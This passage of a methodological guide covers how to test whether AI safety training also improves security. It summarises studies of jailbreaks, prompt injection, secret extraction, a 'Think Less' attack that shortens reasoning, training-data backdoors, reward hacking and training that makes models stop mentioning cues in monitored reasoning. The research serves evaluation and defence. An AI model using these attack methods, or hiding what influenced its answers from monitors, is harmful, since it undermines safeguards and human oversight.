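Even if the team rules out all of these explanations, its own explanation may be wrong. To look for evidence that supports it, the team can change the supposed cause and check whether the security gain changes too.

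The easiest way to test the explanation is usually to vary the method's strength, for example by testing copies of the model saved at several points during training against sycophancy. If sycophancy and the attack success rate fall together, the explanation becomes more plausible. But over-refusal may also be rising, so the team should test every copy on harmless requests too.

A stronger test would be to remove the supposed cause by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples that make it sycophantic again. If pressure-based jailbreaks then return to their old success rate, the gain probably depended on resisting pressure. Any further fine-tuning might weaken refusals, so another copy of the model should get the same amount of training on neutral examples for comparison.

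A team can also replace the supposed cause with something meaningless. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested a defence based on a model's confidence in its answers. Random confidence values worked better than values extracted from the model, so accurate information about confidence can't explain whatever effect the defence had on these models.

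The hardest test to pass by accident is a prediction about an attack that nobody has tried. The team might predict that the gain will carry over to flattery in Portuguese, even though all the training was in English. If the model had only memorised English phrases, the gain should be much smaller in Portuguese. The team has to write down both predictions before running the attack, and check that the original model understands Portuguese well enough for the flattery to work.

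### Longer reasoning as an accidental defence

The most complete published example of this process involves a technique for improving capability. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually solve harder problems when they write more steps. Researchers call the computation this takes *inference-time compute*. It is convenient for testing a mechanism because an evaluator can vary it without retraining the model, so differences in training can't explain the result.

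In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues reported that more reasoning also made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. Both models are now long out of date. The researchers had not trained them to resist these particular attacks, and in the text experiments they changed only the amount of reasoning. The benefit depended on the task:

| Task | Attacker's goal | Effect of more reasoning on attacks |
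|---|---|---|
| Maths problems beside text the model must ignore | A particular wrong answer | Success fell towards zero |
| Answering a question from a web page with planted instructions | A particular word in the answer | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Following clear rules | A broken rule | Success fell |
| Harmful requests in 35 known jailbreaks | A harmful answer | Success fell almost steadily |
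| Harmful requests that another model reworded freely | A harmful answer | Little evidence of any change |
| Classifying altered images | A wrong label | Success generally fell, but not to zero |

The researchers also varied the attacker's effort on the maths problems. One attack filled the text with examples of a model doing what the attacker wanted. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, enough reasoning by the model under attack brought the success rate close to zero.

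In some tests, attacks became more successful with added reasoning before they became less successful. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest reasoning level, succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, and then failed again as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first lacked the computation to follow the attacker's instructions. This is the lost-ability explanation applied within a single model, and a tester who compared only the lowest settings would have concluded that reasoning reduces security.

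More reasoning made the model harder for people to break too. Forty testers attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused prompts that had worked at one level, they succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level but only 19% to 21% at the top three. More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which would not stop an attacker with a few hours to spend.

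The exception for reworded harmful requests matters most for jailbreaks. An attacker model had up to 25 attempts to find a wording that worked, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the test. In one example, the model was asked how people used to get away with plagiarism and gave a general answer about plagiarism and its detection, which the automated judge counted as harmful.

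This explanation is plausible, especially since more reasoning did help when the rules were clear. But they proposed it after seeing the results. To test it, people could remove every rewording that no longer asked for anything harmful and recalculate the curves. If attacks then succeeded less often with more reasoning, ambiguity would explain the exception. If the success rate stayed level, longer reasoning would offer little defence against someone who keeps rewording a harmful request.

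### Two attacks on the mechanism

If reasoning protects the model, an attack that reduces it should restore the model's weakness. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that reduces reasoning, which they called "Think Less". Combined with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, it often worked much better than ordinary examples on o1-mini, though less so on o1-preview. Reasoning also dropped more in o1-mini. This is close to a removal test, and it supports the proposed mechanism. They also checked that most of their other attacks didn't succeed by shortening the reasoning.

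Another result seems to contradict it. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect the model got stuck in unproductive loops and suggest attackers could cause this deliberately.

The two findings are compatible because the experimenter chose the reasoning level but not the length of each response. A difficult problem may lead to both long reasoning and a wrong answer, just as patients who take more medicine are often sicker to begin with. An evaluator who varies the strength of a method should therefore compare results across the assigned settings, because sorting responses by how much reasoning they contain can lead to the opposite conclusion.

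Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their work could be called safetywashing, since longer reasoning improves capability. They reply that Ren's team found a negative correlation between similar security tests and capability. However, that finding concerned differences between models, so it is little evidence about extra reasoning in one model. It would be more useful to compare the same task with and without an attack. If longer reasoning reduces mistakes equally in both cases, it has made the model better at the task but no better at resisting attackers.

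### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI kept the reasoning of its o1 models hidden from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the benefit depended on hiding the reasoning. They used 12 open models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen, Phi and STAR-1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut it off at a fixed limit or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

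They reproduced much of the gain when they looked only at final answers. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the Qwen model QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to about 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed in any model. These requests didn't use jailbreaks, so the result doesn't contradict the gain Zaremba and colleagues measured against known jailbreak prompts.

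Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to instructions in their prompts, which told the model to ignore orders in the outside text or to keep the secret. Longer reasoning gave the model more chance to notice and follow these instructions. Running the same attacks without the instructions would test this explanation. If it is right, extra reasoning should help much less.

They then examined the reasoning itself and counted an attack as successful if the forbidden content appeared there, whatever the final answer. Longer reasoning now made the models look less secure:

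| Attack | Change in resistance as reasoning grew longer |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B | From about 90% to below 20% |
| Secret extraction, R1-Qwen-14B | Down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests, across models | Down by 20% to 40% |

The decline is unsurprising because small chances add up over a long text, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of a leak somewhere in the text is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Writing more can't remove a secret that has already appeared, so this way of counting makes a decline almost inevitable. The experiment's contribution is to measure how large the decline is in real models.

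Whether the decline matters depends on the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues note that a password leaked in the reasoning is a failure even if the final answer is safe, and that harmful instructions may be just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. They consider the decline less worrying for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to control what the model finally does. In their test, a model could fail for mentioning the answer to a planted question in its reasoning, even if it correctly left that answer out of its reply.

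Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a tool call made during that reasoning can do damage before there is a final answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated a model that could use tools while it reasoned, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose to 8,000 tokens. They also cite a competition in which people extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

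### When inputs are far from the training data

Extra reasoning also helped little against altered images. A version of o1 that could process images misclassified 46% of a set of them, and still misclassified 39% at the highest reasoning level shown. To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. According to RICH, extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If a model misidentifies what is in an image, for example by taking a duck for a swimmer, it won't correct the mistake by reasoning for longer from that misidentification.

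The hypothesis predicts that models that have already learned to handle altered images should gain more from extra computation than models that haven't. McDonald and colleagues also stated that, if they were wrong, extra computation would leave the differences between models unchanged or make them smaller.

They tested three related image models with low, medium and high resistance to altered images. An attacker used the model's gradients to change an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. As a defence, the prompt contained a correct description of the image and told the model to trust it over the picture. Repeating the description gave the model more text to process. The average number of steps before the attack succeeded was as follows, with pixel changes measured on a scale of 255:

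| Earlier resistance | Largest pixel change | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Low | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

With changes of up to 16, the attack never broke the most resistant model within 100 steps. With changes of up to 64, five copies of the description raised the number of steps needed to break that model by about 150%, compared with 37% for the medium model and 19% for the weakest. This matches the hypothesis. Smaller changes keep an image closer to the training data and, as expected, the medium model gained more when the limit was 16.

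Much of the gain came from adding the first copy of the description, which changes the instructions as well as the computation. For the most resistant model, going from one copy to five raised the average by 12 steps, but each average had a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. Repeating an irrelevant sentence instead would help show whether the extra computation mattered or only the emphasis.

McDonald and colleagues also returned to the altered pictures that had defeated o1 and asked the models to reason before choosing a label. Only the models with earlier resistance showed a statistically significant gain on attacked pictures. The results for ordinary pictures make this less impressive:

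| Earlier resistance | Ordinary pictures, without and with reasoning | Attacked pictures, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Medium | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| High | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

For the medium and high models, reasoning improved accuracy by almost the same amount on attacked and unattacked pictures. It made them better at recognising pictures in general, but the attack still did about as much harm. The weakest model gained 6.5 points on attacked pictures and the medium one gained 9.5, but with only 200 pictures, that 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

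Their last test used a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, that can reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning produced a significant gain on attacked pictures only after they had trained the model's image-processing part to resist such attacks. This supports the hypothesis, but versions trained with more weight on resisting attacks started with higher accuracy on attacked pictures and gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. They may be right, but then the simple prediction that more resistant models gain more holds only up to a point.

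### Newer reasoning models

Li and colleagues tested nine leading reasoning models in conversations where the attacker kept up the pressure over several messages. Most did significantly better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine, and social pressure worked on some. Self-doubt and conformity accounted for half of the failures. The comparison with models without reasoning can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too.

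The findings on compressed models suggest that better reasoning can also make a harmful answer more useful. An evaluator who varies a current model's reasoning should therefore count refusals and failed attempts separately at each reasoning level.

### The claim that survives

Zaremba and colleagues began with a broad claim that more inference-time compute improves robustness to a variety of attacks, with exceptions. After the two later studies, the evidence supports something closer to this:

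> When a model has a clear rule about what to ignore or keep secret, more reasoning makes an attack of fixed strength less likely to succeed. This holds if the attacker can't see the reasoning, the model takes no actions while it reasons, and the model can interpret the attacked input correctly.

The requirement for a clear rule comes from the failures on reworded harmful requests, and Wu and colleagues' results on plain requests are consistent with it. The conditions about visible reasoning and actions come from Wu and colleagues' experiments. The condition about interpreting the input has the weakest support, because McDonald and colleagues tested it on images and mostly on small models.

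The claim is mainly about prompt injection and the extraction of secrets. For jailbreaks, the evidence consists of results on known prompts and a modest increase in the work required of human testers. A developer who wants to rely on longer reasoning against jailbreaks could start by addressing the remaining disagreement over ambiguity. This would mean giving an adaptive attacker only requests that people agree are harmful however the attacker words them.

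If the hypothesis about training data also holds for text, extra reasoning should help more against planted instructions in a common language than against the same instructions in a rare one, provided the model can follow both and the attacks start with similar success rates. A small team could check this. If extra reasoning helps equally in both languages, closeness to the training data probably matters less for text than it seems to for images.

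## Checking whether other properties got worse

Even if a gain has held up in every test so far, the training may have made something else worse. The training that kept Gemma calm when users rejected its answers had opposite effects on safety depending on where the prompt placed the same information. Gautam and colleagues gave the model biographical facts about one of five people, including Hitler and Genghis Khan, to try to get it to adopt that person's character. A judge then scored its answers from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest). Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

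The test showed a gain or a loss depending on whether the facts came before or after the question, so a team that tested only one order would have missed the other result. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, so it treated facts placed after the question as an instruction to play a role. About a third of the loss also appeared in a control model with ordinary instruction training.

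The evidence that the same training made Gemma much easier to jailbreak is contradictory. The study's main text reports that jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87%, but an appendix labels the same figures as the share of ClearHarm requests the model refused, which would make the change a large improvement. Until someone resolves this, the result can't be counted as either a decline or an improvement. The 47% for sycophancy training comes from the same column of results, so it is also unclear whether that change was an improvement, although a 2-point change means little either way.

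Looking only for gains also distorts the published evidence. Suppose a method makes half of all models 5 points harder to jailbreak and the other half 5 points easier. If teams publish only the gains, readers will see an average improvement of 5 points from a method whose average effect is zero. This can happen without anyone hiding results, because a team that never looks for losses won't find any. Choosing which models to test can have a similar effect. In a blog post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the methods that worked best on their own threats before testing them on other threats. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often such transfer happens.

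### Why a defence can affect other risks

Researchers who study classifiers call these side effects *unintended interactions*. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed them and proposed that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data, and the size of the gap is

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{test}}$$

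Memorisation concerns a single record. It is the difference that including the record in the training data makes to the model's chance of classifying it correctly:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ included}) - P(f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

A defence can increase, reduce or depend on overfitting or memorisation. Differentially private training reduces memorisation by limiting each record's influence. Watermarking depends on memorisation, because the developer plants unusual training records and later proves ownership by showing that the model has memorised them.

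Adversarial training is their standard example of a defence that increases another risk. It protects an image classifier by training it on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

The classifier now has to get each training image right along with every slightly altered version of it. It may manage this for the training images but not for new ones, which widens the gap $G$. That makes membership inference, the attack in the "privacy for free" dispute, easier. Imagine an attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half the records were in the training data, the attacker is right with probability

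$$\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Acc}_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{G}{2}$$

The attacker is right 52.5% of the time when the gap is 5 points and 65% of the time when it is 30 points. Better attacks also use the model's confidence, but even with this simple one, overfitting directly reduces privacy.

Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict two unexplored interactions, and report that their experiments confirmed both. Two correct predictions are encouraging but few, especially for a theory whose causes are broad enough to explain many results after the fact.

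### Measuring interactions with Amulet

Predictions like these need testing. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library for doing so, which covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness and has a common interface for attacks, defences and measurements. A tester can train a model with a defence against one risk and then run an attack that targets a different one.

In one experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested whether differentially private training also blocks backdoors as a by-product. An attacker creates a backdoor by planting training examples that pair a trigger word with a wrong label. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify the sentiment of 67,349 pieces of text, some of which they had poisoned in this way. The table shows how often the trigger worked afterwards, with ε = 1 as the stronger privacy setting.

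| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Thousands of records that push the model in the same direction can have a large combined effect, even if each one has little influence. The defence would have looked excellent in a test with only 67 poisoned records and useless in a test with only 3,367. It also reduced accuracy from about 96% to 94% with ε = 8, and to between 88% and 90% with ε = 1.

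Another experiment shows that a loss can depend on the measure. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. On a set of face photographs, stronger adversarial training raised the agreement between model and copy from 88% to almost 100%, while the defended model's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%. The attacker therefore had a faithful copy of a much worse model, so the rise in agreement alone may overstate the loss. Copying would have been easy if the model had begun giving nearly the same answer to every photograph.

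Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, and its language-model experiments used Llama to sort text into two classes rather than to write replies. Poisoning and privacy attacks matter for chat models too, so that part of the framework still applies. Duddu and colleagues note that generative models overfit little yet can reproduce training text word for word, so overfitting is a less useful guide for these models.

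Neither cause explains why a model trained to stay calm would accept a persona placed after the question. The framework's list of risks also omits jailbreaks, sycophancy and over-refusal. For a chat model, it is more useful to ask what behaviour the training rewards and where else that behaviour would appear. A tester can still use the framework's approach of naming a shared cause, predicting whether another property will improve or worsen, and then measuring that property.

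### Consistency training on misaligned models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for side effects on a large scale. They made 108 deliberately misaligned models from seven open ones, giving each model one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking* is scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes only the known test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice.
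- *Spurious correlation* is reliance on a coincidence in the training data, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- *Sycophancy* meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model generated its own training answers, typically by choosing among several attempts or revising a draft. The other two were ACT, which matches activations, and BCT, which matches responses. The middle column below covers all seven methods, and the last two columns give the average change in percentage points.

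| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy increased here, although Irpan and colleagues had reduced it with ACT and BCT. Africa and Mani explain that both methods train a model to copy its own behaviour on the plain prompt. Irpan's models usually behaved well on that prompt, whereas these models were already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the fault. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed in Llama models that had already had ordinary chat training. A team that starts with a normal chat model therefore has less reason to expect sycophancy to rise.

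As a control, Africa and Mani trained some models on their own answers without scoring or selecting them. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, much as with the consistency methods, but sycophancy hardly changed. Most of the benefit may therefore come from retraining a model on its own output, and the added sycophancy from selecting or revising the answers. Although emergent misalignment decreased in 80% of the control runs, the average reduction was only 0.8 points.

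They also derive a way to predict when selection will do harm. Let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If the method keeps the highest-scoring of $k$ answers, the chance that the kept answer is misaligned is

$$P(\text{misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score. Suppose half of all answers score high and half low, and that 30% of the high-scoring answers are misaligned but only 10% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is misaligned 20% of the time, while the best of three is misaligned 27.5% of the time. A team can estimate $\eta$ from a sample of answers before training anything. In these experiments $\eta$ was usually almost flat, so selection explained little of the overall change, although it may still matter for sycophancy.

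The StrongREJECT score is the closest of these measures to a security test, and it moved most consistently in one direction. The average, here on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A team that measured only reward hacking would have missed this. However, the main text reports no control for this increase, so any further fine-tuning might have had the same effect. The first round of training may also have left some models too damaged to write a useful harmful answer, in which case the second round could have restored their ability rather than weakened their refusals.

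### When the method does not fit the threat

Gautam and colleagues compared BCT with ACT and two other methods that match the model's internal activity. Which methods helped depended on the threat. For prefill attacks, they trained two models directly on prefills, so this was a second use of the methods. BCT reduced the effect of prefills to zero on both models. ACT left it almost unchanged on Llama and increased it from 36% to 80% on Gemma.

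The internal methods had almost nothing to learn from because they compare only the model's internal activity on the prompt, which is identical with and without the prefill. A language model reads from left to right, so words placed at the start of its reply can't affect how it has already processed the prompt. BCT works on the reply itself, but its training also included some examples of refusals, so its perfect score may not be due to consistency alone.

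Two methods that stopped persona attacks also changed how the model handled harmless personas. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, the original model adopted the persona 93% of the time. BCT and a method that matches activity inside the model's MLP blocks, one of its main components, both reduced this to zero. But the MLP method also lowered the safety score on harmless personas, such as Marie Curie, from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100. BCT also stopped the model from adopting the harmless personas. Gautam and colleagues count this as a success, but someone building a museum guide that speaks as Marie Curie might consider it a failure.

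Checking whether a property got worse requires a matched control, just as checking for improvement does. In the calmness experiments, the three internal methods appeared to make frustration worse. After 20 rejections on ordinary requests, the share of highly distressed responses rose from 62.4% to between 84.8% and 89.6%. But it also rose to 78.4% in the control with ordinary instruction training, so more than half of the increase may be unrelated to consistency. On maths puzzles, the same control roughly halved the share, from 89.3% to 46.7%, while the internal methods left it roughly unchanged.

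### Losing a warning sign

A model can also become harder to monitor. When a user's hint changes a model's answer, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentions the hint, so a person or program reading the reasoning can catch the problem. BCT trains the model to reproduce an answer it wrote without seeing the hint. Because that answer never mentions the hint, the training discourages the model from mentioning it.

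*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* tested this by training two small open models with BCT to ignore one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and then testing them on that type and five others. On questions where the cue had switched the answer, both models mentioned it substantially less often after training, both for the trained type and on average across the other five. Models trained on pairs of identical plain questions served as controls, and the study attributes the drop to the consistency objective rather than to fine-tuning in general.

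The total number of undetected failures can rise even as the cue loses influence. Suppose a cue changes 30 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 24 of them, leaving 6 undetected failures. If training reduces the changed answers to 20 but the mentions to 8, the number of undetected failures rises to 12. The real comparison is less exact, because the study collected one response per prompt and some answers would have switched by chance. The questions on which a cue still works after training may also differ from those on which it worked before.

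The study offers an alternative that rewards only the outcome. It samples many responses to the question with and without the cue, and gives each response to the cued version the reward

$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{plain}})(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response chose the suggested answer and 0 if it didn't, and the two $p$ terms are the rates of choosing it with and without the cue. If these rates are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, whatever either says about the cue. This method reduced cue-following on the five new types at least as well as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions on any of them. On the trained type, one of the two models still mentioned the cue less. The method used only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it needed 256 responses to each.

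### A short panel of checks

A small team can't test everything, so it should start with properties that share a plausible mechanism with the method. It should then add a few that don't, because its idea of the mechanism may be wrong. A panel for a model trained against sycophancy might look like this, with the thresholds as illustrations:

| Property to check | Reason for including it | Loss that would matter |
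|---|---|---|
| Accepting a user's correct correction | The model may learn to ignore users who are right | 5 points |
| Mentioning a cue that changed its answer | The training answers may never mention cues | 10 points |
| Staying calm after repeated rejection | Rejection is another form of pressure from the user | 1 point on a 10-point scale |
| Resisting a persona, with the facts before and after the question | The model has to ignore misleading context | 5 points in either position |
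| Resisting instructions planted in a web page | The user applies no pressure | 3 points |
| Not revealing private training text | The property has no obvious link to sycophancy | One confirmed leak |

Sycophancy training made Gemma more resistant to prefills, but its frustration score on maths puzzles rose from 4.50 to 5.91 afterwards. The third check would have caught this loss. Ordinary instruction training lowered the same score to 3.20, so fine-tuning in general is an unlikely cause.

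The team should fix the thresholds in advance, along with its other predictions. Africa and Mani use 5 percentage points, as do Waheed and colleagues. That is a reasonable default, but the right threshold depends on the harm. A 5-point rise in successful prompt injections could be serious for an assistant that reads email and unimportant for one that never receives outside text. If an attack can vary in strength, the team should test at least two levels, because the backdoor experiment gave opposite results at 67 and 3,367 records.

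Finding no significant difference doesn't show that nothing got worse. If two models both fail on 20% of 200 requests, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rate runs from about −8 to 8 percentage points, so the failure rate could still have risen by 5 points. To rule out a 5-point increase, the whole interval has to lie below 5 points. If the method has no effect, a test with separate requests for each model needs about 1,000 requests per model for an 80% chance of ruling out that increase. Testing both models on the same requests reduces the number to roughly 310 if their results differ on 10% of them.

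Each check can therefore end with the team ruling out a loss that matters, finding one, or being unable to tell. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the estimated loss is 2, with an interval from a gain of 2 to a loss of 6. The team can't tell, and shouldn't describe the property as "preserved". If it can run more requests, it should use them on the undecided checks where a loss would do the most harm.

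Running the panel on three training runs of the method and three of the control takes about 12,600 responses, with 300 requests per check and the persona check counted twice. Checks that involve long conversations or repeated attempts need more. The team should publish every result, including undecided ones and those from abandoned checks. Other teams can then combine the undecided results with their own data.

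## Deciding what the result supports and how to report it

After the tests, the team must decide what to claim from the success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of statement that researchers base on the same numbers. If jailbreaks succeeded on 30% of requests against the original model and 18% against the trained one, reporting those figures only describes the test. Saying that jailbreaks succeed less often against the trained model extends the result to requests nobody has tried. Calling the trained model safer is a judgement that also depends on whether the success rate is a good measure of safety.

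A report claiming that a safety method also improved security should distinguish whether the method caused the improvement from whether a product can depend on it, because the two claims need different evidence.

### Four claims and a null result

The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest, and a way to report finding no gain.

| Claim | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Fewer successes on the attacks tested | "The listed attacks succeeded on X% of requests before the training and Y% after it, with one response per request and judge J." |
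| A gain over a matched control on held-out attacks | "Attacks that played no part in the training succeeded X points less often than against a model with the same amount of training but without the method." |
| A higher cost to an adaptive attacker | "An attacker who knew about the training and had N attempts per request succeeded on X% of requests, compared with Y% for the control." |
| A property that a deployment may rely on | "In this product, with its other safeguards, this kind of attacker needs at least T hours to get harmful help. We repeat the test whenever we change the model." |
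| No gain found | "We found no reliable difference from the control. A gain of more than X points on these attacks is unlikely." |

To claim fewer successes on the attacks tested, the team needs only the original model, the trained model and a judge it has checked. The claim has to include the procedure, because the success rate means little without it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. This "attack" had a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. Changing the procedure alone moved the same kind of attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

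The report should also include smaller scoring decisions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes when it reduces the human labels to two classes, but another team could reasonably count them as failures. It also uses a judge model without the usual safeguards, because a model with them may refuse to process harmful text. If a team's judge has those safeguards, the report should state how many responses the judge refused to grade and how the team counted those refusals.

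The team can call a security gain a by-product of the safety method only if the trained model does better than a matched control. The comparison requires several training runs of each model, held-out attacks, and human labels for both models' responses. After the team corrects for the judge's errors, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models should lie above zero, or above the minimum gain if the team set one.

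To support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, the team needs to run an adaptive attack on both models with the same budget and a stopping rule fixed in advance. The success rate at the end of the budget may not show a difference in effort, as happened with MetaSecAlign, whose training mainly slowed the search. The team should therefore report the success rate at several budgets, such as 5, 20 and 50 attempts.

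A null result also needs evidence. The attacks should have worked on the control and, ideally, succeeded less often against a dedicated defence. The interval around the estimated effect should be narrow enough to rule out a gain that matters. Otherwise, the team should report that it couldn't tell whether the method helped.

### An invented evaluation

In this invented example, a team trains a chat model only against flattery. An audit finds no harmful requests, refusals or jailbreaks in the training data, and the training reduces flattery as intended. The team then draws a separate random sample of 400 harmful requests for each model from one large pool and sends them inside published jailbreaks it had not used before. An automated judge scores one response per request.

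| | Original model | Matched control | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, published jailbreaks | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| The same, corrected for judge errors | No labels | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| ASR, adaptive attack on 100 requests | Not tested | 92% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 400 | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The gains for the trained model, in percentage points with 95% intervals, are:

| Comparison | Gain | Does the interval exclude zero? |
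|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 12 ± 5.9 | Yes |
| With the control | 6 ± 5.6 | Yes, barely |
| With the control, corrected for judge errors | 4.2 ± 6.5 | No |
| With the control, under adaptive attack | 2 ± 7.9 | No |

Half of the 12-point drop also appears in the control, so that half probably comes from fine-tuning in general. A team without a control would have attributed the whole drop to the method.

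Nearly 2 of the remaining 6 points, which all looked like a by-product, come from the judge's mistakes. People labeled some of the responses and found that the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from both models, but wrongly flags 5% of the control's harmless responses and only 2% of the trained model's. The control still flatters its users and often begins a refusal by praising the question, which the judge sometimes mistakes for willingness to help. The training removed the praise, so the judge makes fewer mistakes on the trained model.

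Even the interval of ± 6.5 is too narrow. It was calculated as if the judge's error rates were known, although the team estimated them from a sample of labels. It also leaves out variation between training runs, and the team trained each model only once. If the ASR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for the uncorrected gain over the control would widen to 6 ± 7.9 and also include zero.

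Over-refusal rose by 4 points, with an interval of ± 3.5. If the control had refused more requests at random until it also refused 9% of harmless ones, its corrected ASR would have fallen from 22.4% to 21.4%. Random refusals could therefore explain about 1 of the 4.2 points, and extra caution about anything that looks harmful could explain more.

The result still supports the claim that the tested jailbreaks succeeded less often. The team can't correct the original model's 30% because nobody labelled its responses. But if the judge also catches 90% of that model's harmful responses, the drop would disappear only if the judge mistakenly flagged about 17% of the harmless ones, far above the 5% and 2% for the other two models.

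The corrected result does not support the claim of a gain over the control. It also doesn't show that the training has no effect on security, because the interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 11. If the true gain is about 4 points, the team would need roughly 2,000 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting it, though probably fewer if the requests are paired. The team would also need more training runs.

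The claim that the method makes an adaptive attacker work harder also fails at the tested limit of 50 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on nearly every request against both models, so a modest delay couldn't show up in the final success rates. The team can check its logs for a delay, but it didn't plan that comparison, so any difference it finds would be an exploratory result.

No deployment should rely on this model's resistance to jailbreaks, given that the adaptive attacker succeeded on 90% of requests.

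The team could summarise its findings like this:

> The published jailbreaks we tested succeeded on 30% of requests before the model was trained against flattery and 18% after. They succeeded on 24% against a matched control. After correcting for judge errors, we could not distinguish the trained model from the control. The difference was 4.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 10.7), and the interval does not account for uncertainty about the judge or variation between training runs. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 92% of requests against the control and 90% against the trained model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 9%. We do not recommend relying on this training as a defence against jailbreaks.

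Someone could also describe the same data as "a 40% reduction in jailbreaks". The arithmetic would be correct, since 18 is 40% less than 30, but readers would conclude that the method is a defence.

### What a deployment can rely on

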